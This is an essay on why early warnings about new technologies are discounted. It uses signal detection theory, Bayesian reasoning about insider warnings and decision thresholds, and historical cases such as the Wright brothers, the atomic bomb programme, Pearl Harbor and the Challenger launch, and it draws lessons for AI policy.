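# Why early warnings about a new technology are discounted, and what waiting for visible proof means for AI policy

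## Believing a warning and acting on it are separate decisions

An early warning is a claim that a technology, or a harm from it, is coming, made before anyone can observe it directly. Physicists gave such warnings about the atomic bomb, and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) give them today. Some early warnings have come true after years of disbelief. Others came to nothing, and many of those are hard to find now because nobody had a reason to remember them. A government that hears a warning has to judge how probable it is and decide what to do while that is uncertain. In public debate, people often treat these as one decision, as if anyone who doubts a warning must oppose acting on it.

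People who warn about a technology can see it very differently from the people they are warning. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, September 2026) described most people as finding AI only modestly useful, like a smarter Google search, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively feared that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The builders are insiders with first-hand knowledge of the work that produces the technology.

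The reasons to listen to an insider differ from the reasons to listen to an authority, though some people are both. A test engineer two years out of university who has watched an unreleased model work has no public standing, but she may know facts that nobody outside the company can know. She may also hold shares in the company. A celebrated professor who has only read about the model reasons from public evidence, which other people can check.

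An evidence standard is the amount of proof a decision-maker requires before acting. A criminal court needs much more proof to convict than a doctor needs to order a second scan. Under the seeing-is-believing standard, only a demonstrated capability or an actual harm is enough. A government that applies this standard will seldom spend money on a danger that does not exist, but it cannot act on any early warning, however good the argument behind it. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the race to superintelligent AI, says that no single incident may ever be alarming enough to change everyone's mind. Writers on AI policy use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

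### Four outcomes and a trade-off

A yes-or-no decision about an uncertain danger can end in four ways.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Precaution** | Hit: the precaution's cost, and the harm avoided | False alarm: the precaution's cost, for nothing |
| **No precaution** | Miss: the full loss | Correct rejection: no cost |

The prices in the table follow *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025), which assumes that the user acts on every warning. Governments do not act on every warning, so the same event can be classified in two ways. If a government ignores a warning and nothing happens, the person who gave the warning raised a false alarm, while the government made a correct rejection.

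Nobody can avoid both missed dangers and false alarms, because the evidence for real and unreal dangers overlaps. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. The doctor must pick a cut-off, and a lower one catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. In their breast cancer example, a radiologist who follows up any case with a cancer probability above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the cut-off to 2%, she finds 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flags 50 of every 100 healthy women. Which cut-off is better depends on how common the disease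 is and how much harm each kind of error does.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) examined 31 years of US tornado warnings and found an abrupt change in 2012. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, there were calls for fewer false alarms. False alarms then fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that had a warning before touchdown, from about 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. The tornadoes had hardly changed in strength or duration, and forecasters' skill at telling a dangerous storm from a harmless one stayed about the same. Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before warning. They have no direct record of such a decision, but severe thunderstorm warnings, which were not under similar pressure, showed little or no change in the same year.

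Only better evidence reduces both misses and false alarms. The forecasters got better at telling real threats from false ones in the early 1990s, and Brooks and Correia think the most likely reason was a new radar network. Signal detection theory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, separates how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the world from how cautious the decision-maker is. People arguing about technology constantly confuse the two. Two officials can interpret the same evidence the same way and still disagree about whether to act, because one is more concerned about missing a real threat.

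### What an interested witness's word is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief. One starts with a prior, the probability before the new evidence arrives. Ideally it comes from a base rate, meaning how often claims of that kind have turned out true. Then one asks how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is short:

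odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A warning can be weak evidence when it comes from a company that gains from alarm, perhaps because alarm makes its product look powerful. To use invented figures, suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and such a company warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. In 2,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 60 of them. The danger would not be real in the other 1,900, and the company would warn in 760 of those. Of the 820 warnings, 60 would be true, so a warning should raise a sensible listener's estimate only from 5% to about 7%.

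Now suppose that a senior researcher resigns in protest and gives up a fortune in shares, which happens with probability 0.10 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. In the same 2,000 situations there are 10 resignations over real dangers and 19 over unreal ones, so belief rises from 5% to about 34%. Resignations are far rarer than press releases, but they are much better evidence, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and it is 10 for a resignation and 1.5 for a press release. If nobody resigns, belief falls only slightly, from 5% to about 4.6%.

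Both results depend on the assumed probabilities. If researchers also resign over burnout or office politics and present it as protest, the 0.01 might be 0.05, and the same resignation would give a probability below 10%. With the original figures and a prior of 1%, the result is about 9%. Anyone who quotes a number for how far an insider's warning should move opinion has made assumptions like these, usually without stating them.

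A costly act should weigh more than a free statement because the loss it involves screens out people who do not mean what they say. In a brief on AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender would be penalised for backing down from. A resignation most closely resembles one type it lists, the sunk cost, which the sender accepts from the start. Accepting a loss does not screen out people who are sincere but mistaken, so the 0.01 in the example can never be zero.

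An expert's warning can still be biased by her interests. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat expertise and bias as separate quantities. In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert reports at random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side. Suppose a perfect expert has an 80% chance of saying what suits her employer and otherwise reports the truth. If the employer gains from alarm, she warns every time the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not, so her warning raises a 5% prior probability of danger to only about 6%. If the employer gains from reassurance, she warns in 20% of the real cases and in none of the unreal ones, so a single warning from her would be conclusive. No real expert is that reliable, but a claim against the speaker's interest still deserves more weight than the same claim in line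 with it. Young and de‐Wit report that the model predicted how people revised their beliefs in two experiments about a fictional government's policy.

The number of people giving a warning can overstate the evidence for it. Swets and colleagues point out that using the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. Five employees who have all seen the same internal test result are therefore closer to one witness than to five. Hearing from rivals may help, but *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between interested parties does not in general bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A decision-maker who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need the competition. The paper's analysis also assumes that the listener can verify the information,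 which is mostly not possible with a forecast about a technology that does not exist yet.

### When a doubtful warning justifies action

A listener at 7% does not believe the warning in any ordinary sense of the word. Whether he should act is a further calculation, and weather forecasters have a standard form of it. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise the user to take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. This simple version, which Stephenson also uses, assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Few precautions against a new technology would do that, so the rule needs one more term. Act when

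probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the precaution

A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above the action threshold, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the part of the loss it would prevent. With a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and half the loss preventable, the threshold is 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. Someone who discounts the company's self-interested warning almost to nothing still puts the probability at 7%, which is high enough to justify acting.

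In fact the prior of 5% was already above 2%. The precaution was worth taking before anybody said a word, and a quarrel over the company's motives would have been beside the point. A warning matters to a decision only if it carries belief across the threshold, and a costlier or less effective precaution can put the threshold out of its reach. With the loss still at 100:

| Cost | Share of loss prevented | Act above | Company's warning (7%) | Resignation (34%) |
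|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | Do not act | Act |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | Do not act | Act |
| 20 | 50% | 40% | Do not act | Do not act |

In the third row, a cheap measure that hardly works needs as much proof as an expensive one that works. People who argue about warnings tend to focus on how likely the harm is and pay little attention to whether the proposed remedy would help.

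Stephenson calculates how good a warning system must be before heeding it beats never acting. For an event with a base rate of one in thirty and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, a warning must be at least 3.2 times as probable before a real event as before a non-event. This ratio rises without limit as events become rarer, which weakens the case for governments heeding every warning of an unprecedented catastrophe. But people who mainly want to avoid very large total losses should accept more false alarms than people who want the lowest average loss. In Stephenson's example, the first group should accept a false alarm on 23% of the occasions when nothing happens, and the second on 8%. Some of the disagreement about catastrophic risk comes from this difference in aims, and more evidence about the technology would not resolve it.

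Any warning, even an absurd one, passes the rule if the claimed loss is large enough, so the loss needs evidence behind it as much as the probability does. The rule also leaves out option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, because it treats the choice as now or never.

People can doubt a warning and still see reason to act on it. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent, which expressed doubt but was also a reason for alarm, given what such a reaction could do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams takes a similar position on AI. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. However, he knows of no knockdown argument against it, and concludes that the chance of the believers being right should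 weigh heavily on collective decisions. He names no probability or precaution, so his argument establishes that the calculation is worth doing but leaves its result open.

### Why famous warnings cannot supply the base rate

The 5% prior in the example was arbitrary, and familiar stories about people who were ridiculed for warnings that came true can't supply a better one. A base rate has to count all warnings of a given kind, and most of those that proved wrong left no story. Ridicule is also little evidence that a warning is right if people ridiculed the wrong ones just as much. Lists of false alarms are unreliable too, because they can include valid warnings that led people to prevent the disaster.

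Examples can sway people even when they know the examples were hand-picked. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five start-ups that had reached a billion-dollar valuation. One group saw a founder of each company who had graduated from college, and another saw a founder of each who had dropped out. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build such a company. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. The analysis covered only the 1,317 participants who had correctly acknowledged that the examples were selected. The experiment concerned start-ups, and the researchers do not claim the same effect everywhere, but a list of people whose warnings came true is selected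 in the same way.

Lifchits and colleagues also show that a collection of successes can support a valid inference under strict conditions. The successes must be a representative sample of all successes, and we must know how common the feature of interest is in the whole population. For technology warnings, we would need a representative sample of the true warnings and the share of all warnings, true or false, that came from insiders. We could then tell whether insiders are right more often than other people, but not how often they are right.

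Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts, that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. They are therefore over-represented among those who correctly predict an extreme event. The remedy is to judge forecasters on their whole record, including misses and false alarms.

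Hindsight bias distorts even the cases that survive. Once people know an outcome, they think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports an experiment in which 90 participants, recruited from psychology courses, read short scenarios with two possible endings, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. The researchers told some participants the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. These participants put its probability at 58.9% on average, compared with 49.8% among those who had not learned the ending. The bias appeared even though the researchers had explained it to everyone in advance. The sample is small, but the effect is old and well replicated.

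In the same experiment, the people who had given the inflated answer saw the scenario again without the line about the ending. Their average answer fell to 49.2%, although they still knew how the story had ended. A historical warning is best judged in the same way, from the information its first audience had.

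## The aeroplane and the atomic bomb, 1903 to 1941

The Wright brothers and the physicist Leo Szilard are often cited as people who were right before others would believe them. The Wrights had a working aeroplane but would not show it, while Szilard had only an argument, and for five years he lacked the one physical fact needed to make it work. Neither case can supply a base rate, but letters, articles and reports from the time show what the doubters knew and what changed their minds.

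### The Wrights' unseen aeroplane

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They then moved to a cow pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, where on 5 October 1905 Wilbur circled for 39 minutes and covered 24 miles. Some neighbours saw them fly, but few other people knew about the flights, and even fewer believed they had happened.

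The brothers became secretive only gradually. In May 1904 they invited reporters to the pasture, but the engine ran badly, the machine made no more than a short hop, and the reporters lost interest. The Wrights grew more guarded as the aeroplane improved, because they thought a good engineer who watched it fly could copy it. They had no patent until May 1906. They wanted a buyer to sign a contract before watching the trials, and to pay only if the machine performed as promised. They did not fly from late October 1905 until May 1908.

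The US Army was the obvious customer. When the Wrights approached it through their congressman in January 1905, its Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it did not fund experiments and would hear more once the machine was in practical operation. The brothers had not asked for experimental funds. In October they offered the machine again, with payment to follow successful trials, and got much the same answer. When they asked what performance the Army would require, the Board resolved to take no further action until somebody produced a machine that could be seen to fly horizontally with an operator aboard. Wilbur had made such a flight earlier that month, but almost nobody had seen it.

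The Board had reasons to be careful. It had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose flying machine fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, and the press had mocked everyone involved. It also heard from many other inventors of flying machines, nearly all of whom were wrong. But the Board missed that it could accept the Wrights' offer without believing them, because the Army would owe nothing if the machine failed its trials. It could also have sent an officer to Ohio to question witnesses for the price of a train ticket.

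*Scientific American* published its doubts in January 1906, under the headline "The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances". It argued that if anyone had made such flights, American reporters would have found out long before. A lack of reports does count against a claim if reports would be likely were the claim true, but the magazine overrated the reporters. It then wrote to the seventeen witnesses the Wrights had named, received eleven replies, and in April 1906 accepted that the flights had taken place, though nobody at the magazine had seen the machine.

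The disbelief lasted longer in France. Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy patron of aviation, publicly reminded the Wrights that 50,000 francs awaited the first person to fly a circular kilometre. They claimed to have flown nearly forty times as far but did not come to collect the prize. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether they were "fliers or liars". The French could reasonably treat their absence as evidence against them, because most people who could win that prize would have crossed the Atlantic for it. But the Wrights were asking governments for much larger sums, and they feared that a public flight would reveal what they were trying to sell. Their refusal to fly in public increased the disbelief, which made governments less willing to sign the contract that would have ended it. AI companies can create the same problem when they withhold evidence for commercial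 reasons.

In the end, the Wright brothers got their contracts before Wilbur flew in France. Early in 1908 the US Army and a group of French investors each agreed to buy if the aeroplane passed its trials, terms close to those the brothers had offered in 1905. On 8 August Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans. Archdeacon, who had been among the loudest sceptics, publicly admitted that he had done the brothers an injustice.

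### What Rutherford called moonshine

A demonstration could settle the argument about the Wrights because their machine already existed, but in September 1933 nobody could have demonstrated useful atomic energy. That month Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected it were talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the condition he attached, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Published reports soon dropped that condition. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, reported only that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, made a much stronger claim than Rutherford had, that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

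He had good physical grounds. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but as Badash and colleagues explain, only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. With protons of a million electron volts each, an experimenter would therefore put in about six million times as much energy as he got out, a gap that no plausible improvement in the equipment would close.

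Rutherford's audience had also heard thirty years of failed predictions. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and after the lithium experiment one paper predicted the end of "irksome manual labour". Anyone judging by this record would have agreed with Rutherford, and most authorities did. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, endorsed his view in 1933. Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, an exception, was unsure of success but thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

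The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately expected atomic weapons and deliberately played them down, according to the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011). The evidence for this is thin. Rutherford did once suggest to a senior defence official that nuclear research might matter to the country, but Badash and colleagues could not tell whether this was more than idle talk. There is better evidence that he changed his position as the physics changed. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a cheap way to produce large numbers of slow ones.

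Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany after Hitler took power, had seen how this might happen. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) dates the idea to September 1933, when Szilard was crossing Southampton Row in London. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and those four could release eight. After about eighty doublings, the count would exceed the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so Rutherford's six-million-fold loss would not apply.

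Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and his guesses were wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 that relied on beryllium, which does not work. He proposed to Rutherford a chain that used charged particles and, by his own account, was thrown out of the office. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) explains that British physicists correctly considered his mechanisms unworkable. They also suspected that he wanted patents to make money, but he gave the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he complained that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late to act.

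By 1938 Szilard's best remaining candidate was indium, and his own experiments ruled it out. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Anyone judging him by results that Christmas would have counted five years of failed proposals, the last of which he had abandoned himself. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which physicists named fission. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal on 26 January 1939.

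### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard realised at once that splitting uranium might release neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia from Italy and knew more about neutrons than almost anyone, had the same thought independently. Szilard wanted to keep the idea from the Germans and asked Rabi to speak to Fermi. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and so allowed a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

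Rabi did not dispute the ten per cent, but he thought it was well above the level that called for action, while Fermi was using it to describe the strength of his belief. Szilard added that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down a possibility that nobody had established, which protects a scientist from claiming too much. Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions, which protects everyone else if it is. Szilard recorded this story many years later, knowing how it had ended, so his wording may be neater than the original conversation.

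Fermi had grounds for doubt, because in January 1939 nobody had shown that fission released any neutrons. A chain reaction continues only if each fission causes at least one more on average. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, and others enter impurities or uranium nuclei that do not split. If each fission released two neutrons, half of them would have to cause another fission. At the true average of about 2.5, 40% would. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, reasoned that uranium deposits would not still be in the ground if a chain reaction were possible.

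Testing for the neutrons was cheap. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they would pay, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy inventor. He used the money to rent a gram of radium, which he put inside a block of beryllium to make a source of slow neutrons. Fission neutrons would be fast, so he and Walter Zinn could tell them apart from the ones they sent in. They set up at Columbia on 3 March 1939 and saw the fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group soon found them with a different experiment, and so did Frédéric Joliot's in Paris.

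The afternoon's work showed that fission releases neutrons, but not how many, or whether enough would survive in a real block of material. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which Weart says made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard and Fermi then both concluded that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain one, but a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them their mistake.

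A bomb was even more doubtful. In early 1939, physicists pictured one made of tons of natural uranium. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without the kind of fission that sustains a chain reaction. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain one. Weart judges that Fermi, Bohr and the French were entirely correct to think that a natural-uranium bomb was not coming soon, if ever. But nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, which would make a working bomb possible.

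### From the Navy to the Briggs committee

Szilard had difficulty getting support after the March experiment, though he had assumed he would have none. Two weeks after the experiment, George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, made the first approach to the government. He wrote to the US Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, but added, "My own feeling is that the probabilities are against this" (Invention & Technology, *The Atom Bomb Part 1*). Fermi met naval officers on 17 March and was just as cautious. The Navy asked to be kept informed, and one of its advisers, Ross Gunn, telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

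By July Szilard had calculated that graphite would work much better than water for slowing the neutrons, and he asked Gunn for money to speed up the research. Gunn answered that the Navy had almost no way to support it.

That summer Szilard also went to Einstein, who had not heard of the chain reaction but understood it immediately. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that Germany might try to build extremely powerful bombs. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, did not deliver it until 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one member each from the Army and the Navy.

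Szilard also tried industry. On 16 October he asked a chemical company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite. Its research director said that he was a gambling man himself but was not sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The government committee met on 21 October. Szilard recalled that the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied politely that if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. Adamson told the physicists they could have their $2,000. The sum became $6,000, to buy materials for measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

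The committee's report to Roosevelt on 1 November named an atomic bomb as a possibility, according to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. But the money did not arrive until early 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States was running an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the following spring. The government was only partly responsible. Pegram had thought that little could be done over the summer, and Fermi went to Michigan to work on cosmic rays.

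In April 1940 the committee chose to wait for the graphite measurement, despite reports that Germany had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research. An encouraging result came within weeks, yet in June Briggs told a group of scientific advisers, including Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, that he would dissolve the group after that day's meeting. His reason was that if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction followed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that recent immigrants had given the advice. Briggs was weighing the political damage to officials like him from a false alarm against the harm to the whole country if he ignored a warning that proved right.

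Columbia received a contract for $40,000 that November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total. Smyth compares this with the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose budget was already several million dollars.

### A calculation from Birmingham

British officials were sceptical too. After discouraging early results, they moved people from uranium to more promising war work (Fakley, *The British Mission*, 1983). In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, changed this with a short memorandum. They asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235 if nobody slowed the neutrons down.

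The question mattered because slow neutrons would make a poor bomb. The uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split. Fast neutrons act quickly enough, and pure uranium-235 contains no uranium-238 to waste them. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. A bare sphere actually needs about 50 kilograms, but their conclusion still held because an aircraft can carry that much. It could never have carried the tons that physicists had been imagining. They warned that the weapon would be "practically irresistible" and that, because the underlying data were public, Germany might already be building it.

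The memorandum reached Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist. *Britain's Early Input* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) quotes him as still thinking that the chance of anything of real military significance was "very low", but he proposed a small committee to decide what to do and who should do it. It first met on 10 April 1940 and later took the code name MAUD. Tizard doubted the claim but still supported an inexpensive investigation, as Rabi had asked Fermi to do.

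In its July 1941 report, the MAUD committee put the critical mass at ten kilograms and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Its minutes and reports went to Briggs, but the British heard almost nothing back. In late August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why. He found that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant told Briggs's committee that it should work on nothing but a bomb, which would cost $25 million. He then lobbied Lawrence, along with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research.

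Briggs's safe can't explain the whole delay. He kept the findings from the scientists on his committee, but Bush, who could take them to the president, already had a draft of the report. Bush had received it in July from his organisation's London office, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. OSTI says the report was influential because it contained actual plans for a bomb, drawn up by scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt trusted.

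Bush took the question to Roosevelt in the autumn of 1941, summarised the British view and pointed out how uncertain it was. Roosevelt agreed to expand the work. In November, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was feasible, though it was less optimistic than the British about cost, time and destructive power. Smyth writes that the committee did not see the British reports, which would make the two assessments independent. But Fakley writes that it received copies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that a bomb was feasible.

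Officials announced the reorganised programme just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Nobody had yet produced a sustained chain reaction. Fermi's group achieved the first on 2 December 1942, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The government therefore committed itself on the basis of calculations, laboratory measurements and trusted advisers. It had asked for more than Szilard could offer in 1939, but it did not wait for visible proof.

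The forecasts that persuaded the United States were right that a bomb could be built, but they badly underestimated the time and money it would take. The bomb took four years, not the two that were forecast. Oliphant estimated a cost of $25 million. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts US spending over the last three years of the programme at $1.8 billion. That sum paid for two different kinds of bomb, so the comparison is rough, but the estimate was still far too low.

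### What Szilard's foresight achieved

Szilard is often presented as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully acted on it. Katja Grace examined this account in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether the story held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and says nobody had separately vetted them. She credited Szilard with several important correct predictions: the chain reaction itself, a bomb with thousands of times the force of any then in use, and a role for such weapons in the war with Germany.

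Grace found much less evidence that the predictions changed events. The 1934 patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. Szilard persuaded many physicists to withhold results, but the effort largely broke down when Joliot published his neutron measurements, and that publication prompted several governments to start programmes. She thinks Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The Einstein letter led to the Briggs committee, but she found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

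That last finding may slightly understate the letter's effect. The committee's $6,000 helped pay for the graphite measurement, and the result strengthened the case for more funding. Still, the decisive influence in 1941 was a British calculation about uranium-235 and fast neutrons, a different route from the one Szilard had been urging on Washington.

Szilard's case is also a poor argument for trusting insiders over authorities. Rutherford, Bohr, Fermi and Joliot were both, and most of them were more doubtful about a bomb than he was. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi did not believe until 1941 that anyone could build one, although he was doing some of the most important work towards it. A government that had polled the people closest to the science in 1939 would have heard that a bomb was unlikely.

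### What the delay cost

Roosevelt decided to expand the work twenty-six months after the date of Einstein's letter. By Ord's count, a badly run committee with little money held the American programme back for three years, half the war. He notes that spending in the three years after the major commitment was more than a hundred times spending in the three years before. For two years, American physicists also failed to consider a fast-neutron bomb, until the British told them about it.

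Much of this time can't be counted as waste. Experimenters did not confirm the role of uranium-235 until the spring of 1940, and chemists in California isolated plutonium, the other bomb material, only in early 1941. More money in 1939 might have brought these discoveries forward, but nobody knows by how much. The clearest loss is the eight or nine months before the graphite measurement began. Szilard asked for money in July 1939, but the work did not start until the following spring, even though the material cost only a few thousand dollars and everyone agreed that the information was important.

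It is unclear whether the delay did any harm. The warning to Roosevelt was about a German bomb, which Germany never built, even though it had made a moderate political commitment to its own project in 1939, well before the United States did. If the United States had started in earnest two years sooner, it might have had a weapon before Germany surrendered in May 1945. That could have shortened the war in Europe or destroyed European cities, and we cannot tell from the history of the delay which would have happened.

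## Research on why warnings are not believed, 1962 to the present

The officials who turned away the Wrights and Szilard had reasons particular to their cases. Since the 1960s, political scientists, psychologists and economists have looked for causes that recur across ignored warnings. In some of their explanations, the listener makes a mistake, while in others the listener judges poor evidence about as well as anyone could.

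### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year before Pearl Harbor, yet the attack surprised the government. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, asked why. Her answer, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises it, was that nobody saw the signals amid the noise. A signal is information that points to the real danger, and noise is the other information that arrives with it and looks just as important at the time.

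According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence in 1941 pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In terms of Bayes' rule, many of the signals made war more probable but had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for Hawaii over other targets, because a fleet's preparations to sail are about as likely if the target is Manila as if it is Honolulu.

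The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces part of it. Schelling added more ordinary causes, such as procrastination, internal disagreement and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He also thought people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late. An organisation can therefore come to require visible proof without ever deciding to.

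Wohlstetter studied a single failure and knew how it had ended. She acknowledged that a signal is always clear after the event. To judge how well the analysts did, one would also need to examine the equally convincing signs of attacks that never came.

Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that no reform could eliminate intelligence failures. He blamed leaders' psychology more than analysts' failure to find the facts, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies have their own problems. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so leaders take it less seriously. Preparing for the worst case in every crisis is expensive and may provoke the enemy. A devil's advocate is easy to ignore because he would have disagreed whatever the evidence was.

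Betts argued this case without counting successes and failures. His argument is a good reason to expect that some warnings will always fail, but it does not follow that all warning systems are equally bad. The tornado forecasters who got new radar in the early 1990s missed fewer tornadoes and raised fewer false alarms.

### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted no launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,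 killing all seven people aboard.

Engineers later testified that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. At earlier reviews they had to prove that a launch was safe, but that evening they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold.

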